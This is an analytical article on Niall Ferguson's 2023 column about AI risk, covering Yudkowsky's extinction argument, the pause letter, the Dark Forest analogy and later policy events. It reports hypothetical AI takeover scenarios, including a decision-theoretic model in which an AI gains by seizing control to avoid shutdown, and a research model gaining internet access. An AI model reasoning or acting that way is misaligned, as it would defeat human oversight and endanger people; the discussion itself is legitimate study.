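# Niall Ferguson's 2023 column "The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them"

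## Ferguson and the AI debate of spring 2023

"The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them" is a column by the Scottish-born historian Niall Ferguson. Bloomberg Opinion published it on 9 April 2023, and the trade magazine Financial Advisor reprinted it. Ferguson responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, who had warned that a machine much smarter than people would kill everyone on Earth. Ferguson thought people should take the warning seriously and described the newest AI programs as an inhuman intelligence that people had built.

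The column came out less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the program that set off the debate, and eleven days after Yudkowsky published his warning. Ferguson had been writing about AI since at least 2021, partly in connection with Henry Kissinger.

### Ferguson before GPT-4

Ferguson is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. According to the biographical note to a talk by Ferguson (2021), he had written sixteen books, including *Empire*, *The House of Rothschild* and the first volume of a life of Kissinger, and became a Bloomberg Opinion columnist in 2020. He was still working on the second Kissinger volume in 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Niall Ferguson*.

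Ferguson's 2021 history of disasters, *Doom: The Politics of Catastrophe*, discusses AI. He recalled in the column that he came across Yudkowsky while researching the book, and took from him the idea that somebody might unwittingly create an AI that turns on its makers. Ferguson gave the example of people telling an AI to halt climate change, and the AI concluding that the best solution is to annihilate *Homo sapiens*. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. The example is easy to grasp, but it suggests that a more carefully worded instruction would solve the problem. Yudkowsky's own view is bleaker. He argues in his 2023 essay that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people at all, however well they phrase the request.

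In 2021 Ferguson did not think any of this likely. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him that June for *Niall Ferguson on Why We Study History*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler (2021). Ferguson gave a very low probability both to an extinction-level event of the kind that worries the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to the "singularity", in which converging technologies produce superhuman beings with very long lives and artificial general intelligence to help them. He expected something "rather more mundane", and suspected that people find the end of the world believable because they inherited the idea from religion. In the same answer he said that nobody can really attach probabilities to such events, which is hard to reconcile with calling them very improbable. Still, his view was clear enough to make the 2023 column a change of mind, at least about which scenarios deserve attention.

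### Kissinger, the Incas and "inhuman intelligence"

Kissinger, US secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, became interested in AI at a conference around 2015. He had nearly skipped the session on it, he recalled in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*. The speaker described a program that had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself and correcting its mistakes. Kissinger worried about machines that gain knowledge through processes of their own and apply it to ends that people may have no category for. He asked whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them".

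Kissinger's comparison of AI to the Spaniards' arrival among the Inca is more about comprehension than malice. He mentioned the science-fiction plot in which AI turns on its creators, but thought AI was more likely to misread instructions because it lacks context. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation that produced racist abuse. He also worried that AI would reach correct conclusions it could not explain, and that it would alter human thinking, as it had already altered Go by treating the game as something only to be won. The Inca parallel is historically loose, because an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the empire before the Spaniards arrived, and their appetite for gold was not hard to understand. But Kissinger had pictured a stronger, stranger intelligence arriving from outside in his 2018 comparison, five years before Ferguson wrote of aliens.

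In 2019 Kissinger argued against halting AI in a second *Atlantic* article, written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Attempts to halt AI, they wrote, would hand the future to whoever had the courage to carry on; the passage appears in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019). They expanded the article into a book, *The Age of AI* (2021), which was calmer still. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, found that the book lacked Kissinger's 2018 alarm about AI making large mistakes quickly.

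Ferguson reviewed *The Age of AI* for the *Times Literary Supplement*, and was more frightened than its three authors. Judging by the long extracts that the Dutch novelist Arnon Grunberg reproduced on his blog, in *Descartes*, Ferguson's chief fear in 2021 was of governments. He thought the book underplayed the risk that states, above all China, would use AI to watch everyone and punish dissent. In discussing war, he picked out its account of AlphaZero, a chess program that trained itself within hours and won by giving up pieces human players consider vital, including its queen. The authors had asked what would happen if an AI advised a commander-in-chief to sacrifice citizens on the same principle. Ferguson added that America's undemocratic rivals had no reason to copy its promise to keep humans in charge of lethal decisions. He ended by proposing that AI be renamed "II", for inhuman intelligence.

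Kissinger had also said that "artificial intelligence" might be a misnomer, for nearly the opposite reason. He doubted the word "intelligence" because he thought the machines were memorizing and computing on an unprecedented scale, which was not thinking as people had known it. Ferguson kept "intelligence" but replaced "artificial" with "inhuman". Grunberg was unpersuaded, replying that humans had shown plenty of inhuman intelligence in the twentieth century and that he could not find a clear reason in the review to trust human intelligence more. His complaint is fair, because the extracts use "inhuman" to mean both *unlike us* and *cruel*, and an intelligence can be unlike ours without being cruel.

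### What GPT-4 was

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It was then the most capable AI model available to the public. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network first trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer and act usefully.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "Henry Kissinger served as secretary of", a good model assigns nearly all the probability to "state". The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Producing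 an essay takes a thousand or more repetitions. In the column, Ferguson borrowed the physicist Stephen Wolfram's description of this loop, in which ChatGPT repeatedly works out what the next word should be.

The model's weights start as random numbers, so its first guesses are no better than chance. During training, a program computes the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a 50% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. In the later stage, people compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust the weights to make the kinds of answers people prefer more likely.

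Engineers choose an LLM's training text, the structure of its network and how its output is scored, but they don't write the rules by which it answers. Training calculates the model's weights, and in 2023 nobody could examine those weights and work out in any detail why a model had given one answer rather than another.

Predicting the next word can be a demanding task, though some people took comfort from how modest it sounds. To predict the next line of a mathematical proof well, a model needs some process that functions like following the proof. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4, reported in March 2023 that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law without special prompting, at close to human level. In one test, they asked it for a proof in verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and it wrote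 one.

### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, cited Bubeck's report and OpenAI's own technical report in its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to support the claim that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Both reports came from interested parties, since Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI. The institute dates the letter 22 March, though it drew wide attention a week later. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The letter had more than 15,000 signatures by the time of Ferguson's column and later passed 31,000.

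The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers, with governments imposing it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. Meanwhile, governments would develop oversight of AI, including regulators, tracking of large stores of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, and legal liability for harm.

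The request was narrow. The institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking a ban on AI research or on products already on sale. The signatories also pointed to precedents, such as societies' restraint over human cloning and changes to the human germline.

The letter's weak point was its threshold, because it did not define "more powerful" and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4. An outside inspector would have had no agreed limit to check against. The signatories also gave such mixed reasons that a person could have signed out of worry about jobs alone. They asked whether people should automate away fulfilling jobs, build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, risk losing control of civilization, or let machines flood the world with propaganda.

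### Yudkowsky's case for shutting it down

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and had spent some twenty years trying to interest people in the problem. He replied to the letter in TIME on 29 March, writing that he respected those who had signed and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

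Yudkowsky was concerned with the point at which AI becomes smarter than people, which he thought a laboratory could pass without noticing. He argued roughly that an AI can in principle be made to care about human beings, but nobody knows how to do it, least of all with systems that consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Unless someone makes an AI care, it will not. Such an AI need not hate people to be a danger to them, because they are made of atoms that it can use for something else. In a conflict with a much greater intelligence, he argued, people would lose outright. He compared their position to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first.

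He also told readers to imagine AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", rather than as a clever thing stuck inside the internet. This civilization would start out confined to computers but would not stay there. He pointed out that laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, so an AI could get living matter built without having a body. The title of Ferguson's column echoes the image of an alien civilization.

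Yudkowsky argued that people could not make superhuman AI safe by trial and error, as engineers usually would, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its abilities in 2023, and he thought this safety work could easily take half as long. Yet OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI solve the problem, and in his view DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan. He therefore forecast that the most likely result of building superhuman AI, under anything like current conditions, was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

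Yudkowsky's argument depends most on the claim that an AI will not care about people unless someone knows how to make it care. He stated this in the essay more than he argued for it. A reader might reply that a model trained on human writing could pick up some human concern. His answer, as far as the essay gives one, is that nobody can look inside the model and check. That is a strong reason for caution, but a weaker one for near-certainty of disaster. Some readers noticed the gap. In the *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, one member reported showing the essay to four friends outside that community. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured a drastic slowdown because experts took the possibility seriously. Another also wanted safeguards, but found the essay overwrought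 and thought its argument skipped steps.

Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

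That last passage drew most of the anger. Yudkowsky added two notes within days. He wrote that he meant states should bomb a rogue data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he had not called for nuclear strikes. He granted that striking a country that had signed no agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

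On the forum, one critic argued that the case for the plan depended on p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. At Yudkowsky's figure, which the critic put above 99 per cent, the critic thought the added danger of nuclear war was worth accepting. At under 20 per cent, which the critic took to be the view of most AI experts, the critic called the plan "absolutely insane". This second conclusion does not quite follow, because a one-in-five chance of everyone dying would still justify a good deal of risk if the moratorium really removed it. The lower figure does leave more hope for gentler measures, and so more reason to try them before resorting to the airstrikes.

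Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan; he wrote in the second note that he expected everyone to die. He repeated the forecast in the title of a 2025 book with Nate Soares, a colleague at the institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book under the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

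## What the column argued

Ferguson (2023) began *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* with Yudkowsky's forecast that everyone on Earth would die. Under the headline, Bloomberg wrote that the Cassandras had "a very good point", a line reproduced in the blog post *Will AI Be The Death Of Me?* (2023). Ferguson also repeated Yudkowsky's joke version of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in capacity about every two years. In the joke, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

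In Ferguson's reading, Yudkowsky and the signatories of the pause letter had the same motive and disagreed only about whether anyone could devise an international framework for AI within six months. Ferguson thought Yudkowsky was "almost certainly right" that nobody could. This greatly understates their disagreement. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and a decade of negotiation might not change that. But treating the problem as one of slow diplomacy allowed Ferguson to bring in the history of arms control.

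### The comparison with nuclear and biological weapons

Ferguson called nuclear and biological weapons the "obvious analogy". People saw early on that both could kill on a vast scale, yet efforts to control them took far longer than six months and only partly worked. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, did limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and the superpowers eventually cut their arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets never stopped their research. Ferguson added that dangerous biological work continued in China and elsewhere, including experiments on coronaviruses. He thought it increasingly likely that these experiments had caused the Covid-19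 pandemic, a claim on which scientists were divided.

Ferguson concluded that if AI was as dangerous as these weapons, a six-month pause would achieve little, and that a complete moratorium had "about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan". He recommended no policy himself, and he did not consider an intermediate option, a treaty limiting who may train the largest models. Such a treaty would be more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which by his own account partly worked, than like the Baruch Plan.

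He conceded one difference from the older weapons, that private companies do most AI research. Citing the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, he put private investment in AI at $92 billion in 2022, more than half of it in the United States. Companies had produced 32 significant machine-learning models, compared with three from universities. "Good luck turning all that off," he wrote. But the same figures could support the opposite conclusion. In 1946 Washington needed the agreement of a rival state, whereas companies have to obey the law where they operate, and more than half of this investment was in one country. The American government would have faced fierce lobbying and could not have stopped Chinese firms, but private ownership alone does not make AI harder to control than the bomb.

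### The critics and their interests

Ferguson wrote that whether AI resembles the bomb "depends on your taste in science fiction". Skynet, in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, is a defence computer that goes rogue and tries to wipe out humanity with a nuclear attack. The "digients" in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) are software pets and companions that are rather like baby chimpanzees and take a long time to become intelligent. They are harmless, and the moral problem in the story is that people want to exploit them as slaves or sex toys. According to Ferguson, Yudkowsky's critics wanted everyone to believe that AI is "more digient than Skynet".

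The critics he quoted do not really fit that description. Matt Parlmer, founder of the machine-tool firm GenFab, came closest. He called Yudkowsky and his allies "hardline anti-AI cultists", said Skynet was not coming, and argued that a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, told his staff he had used GPT-4 and the image generator Dall-E to make his nine-year-old a book about a World Cup between stuffed animals, and urged them to experiment too. Tyler Cowen, a fellow Bloomberg columnist, asked what anyone would have learned from suspending social media for six months in 2006, given that people still argue about its effects. He also doubted that Chinese companies would join a pause.

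Ferguson thought AI's most eloquent defender was his old friend Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, who had used AI to generate about half the text of his book on the subject. As Ferguson paraphrased him, Hoffman wanted people to trust responsible developers, because restraining them would leave the work to the bad guys.

Ferguson answered that AI's defenders all seemed to be "quite heavily invested in AI", and that most of them admitted at least some risk. The second point matters more, because anyone who accepts some chance of catastrophe ought to explain why the risk is worth taking. The charge of self-interest applies more to Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, than to Thompson or Cowen, and it does not answer Cowen's questions. Ferguson had already partly agreed with Cowen when he wrote that a six-month pause would achieve little.

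Ferguson called his view "disinterested". He said that he had no investments in AI, that journalism was his hobby, and that no existing AI could write a better biography of Kissinger than he could, partly because machines could not read many of the documents. But he also runs Greenmantle, an advisory firm, and LLMs can produce advice as well as journalism. He therefore had a small stake, though if anything it gave him a reason to want AI restrained.

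Ferguson's history of OpenAI is better evidence about interests. He recalled hearing Sam Altman, one of its founders, predict around 2016 that self-driving vehicles would put every American truck driver out of work within five years. OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders thought AI dangerous. LLMs then turned out to need more computing power than a nonprofit could afford, so Altman created a for-profit arm and sold Microsoft a large stake. Altman still said he wanted to avoid a race to build dangerous systems, but he was now in one, against Musk and Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Ferguson showed how competition can lead people to build what they may sincerely fear. He was less reliable on why OpenAI turned to LLMs. He attributed this to the difficulty of teaching neural networks to drive, but OpenAI's early projects were in video games and robotics.

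### "Inhuman intelligence" and *The Dark Forest*

Ferguson was worried about LLMs. He exempted most other AI, including DeepMind's AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins. He quoted a monologue about restaurant inspectors that GPT-4 had written for Hoffman in the style of the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, and after reading the Microsoft report on GPT-4 he called the model "much smarter than me". He cited a proof in verse, a drawing of a unicorn, an animation and a high-school mathematics problem. These are weak evidence of superhuman ability because skilled people can manage all of them, and Yudkowsky was warning about something far more capable than GPT-4.

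Ferguson then reused the phrase "inhuman intelligence" from his 2021 review of Kissinger's book, and added that people had trained this intelligence "to sound convincingly like us". This intelligence reminded him of *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, in which the technologically superior Trisolarans set out to invade Earth. He wrote that people were now building the aliens themselves, so the aliens did not have to make the journey. In his reading, the novel's core lesson is that the aliens must destroy us if we are not quick to destroy them.

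Ferguson listed three axioms of the novel's "cosmic sociology", but the novel has only two. In Liu (2015), *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie explains them to a younger scientist, Luo Ji. The first is that survival is the primary need of civilization, and the second is that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. She says that Luo Ji will also need two concepts, "chains of suspicion" and "the technological explosion", but leaves without explaining either. Ferguson's third axiom combines those concepts with Luo Ji's eventual conclusion that the universe obeys the law of the jungle, so he listed as an assumption a conclusion that needs an argument.

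*The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* (Zhang, 2024) explains the chain of suspicion. One civilization cannot tell whether another is benevolent, whether the other thinks the first is benevolent, what the other believes about the first's beliefs, and so on without end. The technological explosion makes matters worse, because a weak civilization may overtake a strong one before the strong one notices. Luo Ji concludes that each civilization is like an armed hunter in a dark forest, who must hide and must shoot at the first sign of anyone else.

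Changkun Ou, in *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), checked this reasoning with computer-verified proofs and found that the two axioms do not lead to the dark forest by themselves. Suppose that two civilizations have found each other. A strike succeeds with probability *q*, and the other side will strike with probability *r*. Let *M* be the loss from extinction and *K* the cost of striking. Waiting costs *rqM* on average. Striking costs *K* plus (1 − *q*)*qM*, because a failed strike exposes the attacker to a return shot. Striking first is better only if

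*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

The last term is tiny when extinction matters far more than the cost of a strike. If nine strikes in ten succeed, a civilization does better to shoot once it thinks the chance of being shot at is more than about 10 per cent. If only three in ten succeed, it does better to wait until that chance passes 70 per cent. Ou also found that peace can hold if the two sides can verify each other's intentions or communicate quickly and often, or if somebody can enforce agreements.

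The case for striking first is weaker still if others may be watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considered a civilization whose neighbour is certain to keep attacking it. An unseen third party might punish a first strike, or help a civilization that held back. In one three-round example, striking is certain to be the better choice only if a third party's chance of acting is at most about 45 per cent. Over some two hundred rounds, the limit falls to about 4 per cent. The astrophysicist Moiya McTier objected more simply, in National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, that even cultures on Earth do not all behave like this.

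GPT-4's situation was very different from that of a distant civilization. Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* traces the distrust in the novel to vast distances and to differences in biology and society. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on computers it could control, got answers in seconds, and could test the same model thousands of times, retrain it or switch it off. GPT-4 had also learned from human writing. As in the novel, people still had grounds for suspicion, because nobody could read GPT-4's intentions, if it had any, from its weights, and a model trained to please people may sound reassuring whatever it would do elsewhere. But the suspicion would have been mutual only if GPT-4 cared about its own survival and feared people, and Ferguson gave no reason to think it did.

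A future AI might have a motive to fight people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when such an AI would gain by seizing control. Suppose it receives one unit of reward per period and values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. If people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period, obedience is worth about 50 units to it. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus its losses in the fight, so it gains by fighting unless those losses exceed about 49 units. If people would never shut it down, obedience is worth 100 units and it has no reason to fight. This is close to Liu's logic, because the human threat creates the AI's motive.

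People design the machine, so they can try to give it a strong aversion to harming or disobeying them, which nobody could do to the Trisolarans. Saklakov cautions that checking whether they have succeeded may be too hard to compute. The model also assumes that a takeover attempt always works, which would have been a very implausible assumption about GPT-4.

The novel is also a poor fit for Ferguson's point about imitation, because its aliens cannot lie. Liu's Trisolarans display their thoughts to one another as they think them. A human collaborator tells them about a wolf that eats a grandmother, puts on her clothes and talks its way into the house where the children are. The Trisolarans cannot follow the story because they assume that children who could communicate with the wolf would know what it wanted. According to LitCharts' *The Dark Forest Summary*, humanity exploits this weakness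 by appointing strategists to defeat the invaders through deceit. Ferguson's machine that sounds like us resembles the wolf much more than the Trisolarans.

At the end of the novel, Luo Ji threatens to broadcast the locations of both worlds to anyone listening, and the Trisolarans turn back, so neither side destroys the other. The peace fails in the next book, as Zhang recounts, and other civilizations eventually destroy both worlds, so Ferguson was right about how bleak the trilogy is. But he did not follow his own lesson through. If people must destroy the aliens first, they should shut AI down, which he had already dismissed as hopeless.

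Yudkowsky, by contrast, used his image of an alien civilization to convey an AI's speed and power. Liu's civilizations kill out of fear, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would kill out of indifference, so the weaknesses of the Dark Forest argument do not apply to his. In TIME, he also told readers not to imagine a bookish mind inside the internet "sending ill-intentioned emails".

### Two routes to disaster

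After introducing his aliens, Ferguson gave two explanations of how they might destroy people. He gave both within a few paragraphs and did not clearly separate them.

The first began with another novel, John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951). Triffids are carnivorous plants that people farm for their oil. They are manageable until most of humanity goes blind, and then they start killing. Ferguson quoted the narrator's remark that people had benefited from triffids "as long as the conditions were to their disadvantage". He suggested that GPT-4 or GPT-5 might "turn triffid" because people were feeding it all the world's data, much of which indicates that human activity is changing the climate dangerously. The obvious solution, he reasoned, would be to kill most or all of humanity, which would also save energy for GPT-6 and its successors.

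Wyndham's plants are a poor fit for Ferguson's scenario. They become deadly because people have lost their sight, and the lesson is about relying on something that is safe only while its owners are strong, whereas Ferguson's model becomes deadly because of text it has processed. The version in *Doom* was more plausible because the AI was carrying out an order, and nobody gives one in the column. Being able to predict sentences about global warming does not give a model the aim of stopping it, and those sentences mostly treat warming as bad because it hurts people. The remark about saving energy is closer to Yudkowsky's argument, in which an AI would also have a use for resources that people are using, but Ferguson made it in passing.

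His second answer does not require a hostile AI. AI would destroy people, he wrote, by using its power to mimic them "to drive us individually insane and collectively into civil war", and he cited a Belgian man who had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot. That wording still makes the AI sound as if it intends harm, but he took this back in the next paragraph. He quoted Manny Rincon-Cruz, a colleague at the Hoover Institution, who said that LLMs do not manipulate atoms or bits but "manipulate us". Ferguson then explained that the risk was less that GPT-5 would "decide" to wipe people out than that people would tear themselves apart by using LLMs for "ignoble or nefarious ends".

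Ferguson had prepared for this point earlier, in his argument with Hoffman. Hoffman had asked GPT-4 what the worst effects of LLMs on culture would be. It listed unemployment among writers, bland sameness, and manipulation, including fake news, scams and deepfakes (AI-made video, audio or images that pass for recordings of real people or events). Ferguson thought manipulation "a much, much bigger problem" than Hoffman allowed. He was astonished that Hoffman had written a whole book about AI without seriously considering what it would do to American politics, after what social media had done in 2016. He compared the future to Raskolnikov's nightmare in *Crime and Punishment*, in which all humanity goes mad and people slaughter one another.

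Ferguson ends the column on this second danger, that people who control AI well enough will do harm with it, whereas Yudkowsky feared an AI that nobody could control. The second danger would not require superhuman intelligence, and a moratorium on training larger models would leave GPT-4 available to every propagandist. The pause letter, which Ferguson had treated as the milder document, comes closer to his concern because its signatories did worry about machine-made propaganda. In his last joke, Ferguson wrote that anyone who could not foresee the coming flood of deepfakes should email Yudkowsky, but should make sure that "it's really him who replies". The joke also shows the change in focus, since a deceptive email is almost exactly what Yudkowsky had told people not to picture.

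### The predictions

Most of Ferguson's forecasts are too loose to test, and he named a year for only one of them.

| What Ferguson expected | Time given | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A complete moratorium has almost no chance | None | Yes, by whether governments adopt one |
| A six-month pause would achieve little | None | Only if a pause takes place |
| Nobody can devise an international framework for AI in half a year | Six months | Roughly, since he did not define a framework |
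| Millions of writers, lawyers and journalists will have to retrain | None | Partly, from employment figures |
| People will use GPT-4 to flood politics with deepfakes | 2024 | Yes, but he set no measure of a flood |
| GPT-4 or GPT-5 might turn on people over climate change | None | Only if it happens |
| People's misuse of LLMs could tear society apart | None | Hardly, without an agreed measure |

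Ferguson's forecast that the writers would retrain as truck drivers was partly a joke, because Altman had expected AI to replace truck drivers.

Even the forecast for 2024 needs some interpretation. GPT-4 produced text and could not have made a fake video of a candidate, so it is fairer to read Ferguson as meaning AI tools in general. He also did not say whether a flood meant many fakes or a large effect on voters. His fear of social collapse depends on the effect, since people could make millions of deepfakes without changing an election.

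## How the column was received and how its predictions turned out

Several publications reprinted Ferguson's column, but few people responded to it. Financial Advisor and the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld ran Bloomberg's text. The journal *Horizons* printed a lightly adapted version in summer 2023, without the line "Do I have your attention now?" The blog *Will AI Be The Death Of Me?* quoted the opening at length and joked about Ferguson's work as a consulting historian, but disputed nothing in the column. Ferguson also discussed the column's theme in a podcast interview, The Spectator's *Why AI won't kill you and what Sam Altman got wrong*.

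Hoffman, Cowen and Yudkowsky do not seem to have published replies to the column. Hoffman continued to criticize the pause letter. Fortune (2023) reported that he called the idea of a pause "foolishness" at a conference that September. He argued that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer. He also compared AI to cars, which people developed before they knew much about seat belts or crumple zones.

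Ferguson's colleagues gave the fullest response ten days after publication, on *GoodFellows*, a Hoover Institution talk show (2023). Ferguson said he was "with Elon Musk on this" but would not go as far as Yudkowsky. He also mentioned he had not yet used GPT-4, which he had described in the column as much smarter than himself.

The economist John Cochrane thought everybody had lost their minds. He said that an LLM was a mimic and a useful tool, and that pundits had never foreseen the effects of an invention on this scale. Ferguson replied that George Orwell had done so in 1945, when he predicted that the atomic bomb would produce a cold war. Cochrane compared the fear of misinformation to the Catholic Church's likely view of the printing press. He also asked who the "we" was in "we need to stop AI". In practice, he said, it meant federal regulators, and he expected them to use the power for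 censorship.

Ferguson answered that treaties had restrained nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and made the world safer. He was more hopeful about arms control here than in the column, where he had used the same history to show how little a pause would achieve. Cochrane accepted that there should be agreements on dangerous weapons, but thought AI was where physics had been in 1923, when it was too early to know what to ban. H.R. McMaster, a retired general and former national security adviser, partly sided with Ferguson, saying that people using AI would kill people, rather than AI itself.

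### AI development and jobs

No laboratory took the six-month pause the letter called for in 2023. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Ferguson was also right that nobody would devise an international framework within half a year. The nearest thing was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on identifying AI's risks. It came more than seven months after the letter and set no limit on training.

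Investment in AI grew enormously after the column appeared. Ferguson had cited $92 billion of private investment worldwide in 2022. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The two figures measure different things, because capital spending covers data centres and equipment, some of it unrelated to AI, but the growth is clear. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) used estimates of $4 trillion to $9 trillion of investment by four companies over the next five years. His nine constraints on American and Chinese AI development included electricity, chip factories and the capacity of capital markets, but not American regulation. On the day he published the paper, President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary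 government review 30 days before release.

The case for slowing down became much more respectable in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Ferguson (2026) writes in *AIpocalypse Now* that Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Altman told the UN Security Council that nobody should train a model without a very strong case that people could keep it under control. But the journalist Nick Bryant (2026) complained in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month, they agreed on little about AI beyond calling it "super intelligence".

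OpenAI did pause some of its training twice in 2026. It announced a two-week halt in August, Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 29 September several companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters.

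None of this comes close to the moratorium Ferguson thought impossible, or even to the six-month pause. One company stopped for eleven days while its rivals carried on, and the accord provides for audits rather than limits on training. His other claim, that a six-month pause would achieve little, remains untested. But OpenAI's pauses count against his remark "Good luck turning all that off", because a company can switch off its own models easily enough, though getting all its competitors to do the same is difficult. OpenAI says that a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

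Ferguson's half-joking forecast that millions of writers, lawyers and journalists would have to retrain is harder to judge. In the best-known employment research, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. As Ferguson summarised it, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs fell 6 per cent in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or 16 per cent after adjusting for other factors, while older workers' employment rose. Critics attribute some of the fall to interest rates. Even if AI caused all of it, young workers lost the most, whereas Ferguson had expected nearly everyone who writes for a living to suffer.

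### Deepfakes in the 2024 election

Ferguson repeated his forecast about the 2024 election in two *GoodFellows* discussions in 2023. In April he told viewers that if social media had driven them crazy in 2016, they should wait to see what LLMs would do in 2024. In August he pressed Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, on the subject in an episode from the Hoover Institution (2023). He theorized that an invention attracts first nerds, then crooks, and then campaign operatives. Li said she was a proud nerd and was losing sleep over it. Cochrane disagreed, saying that people were spreading plenty of political disinformation without chatbots and that government control of information was the greater threat to democracy.

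In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tried to find out how typical this was in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They sorted every case in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world by whether anyone had meant to deceive. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar material made without AI, using actors, video editors or Photoshop, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each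 time.

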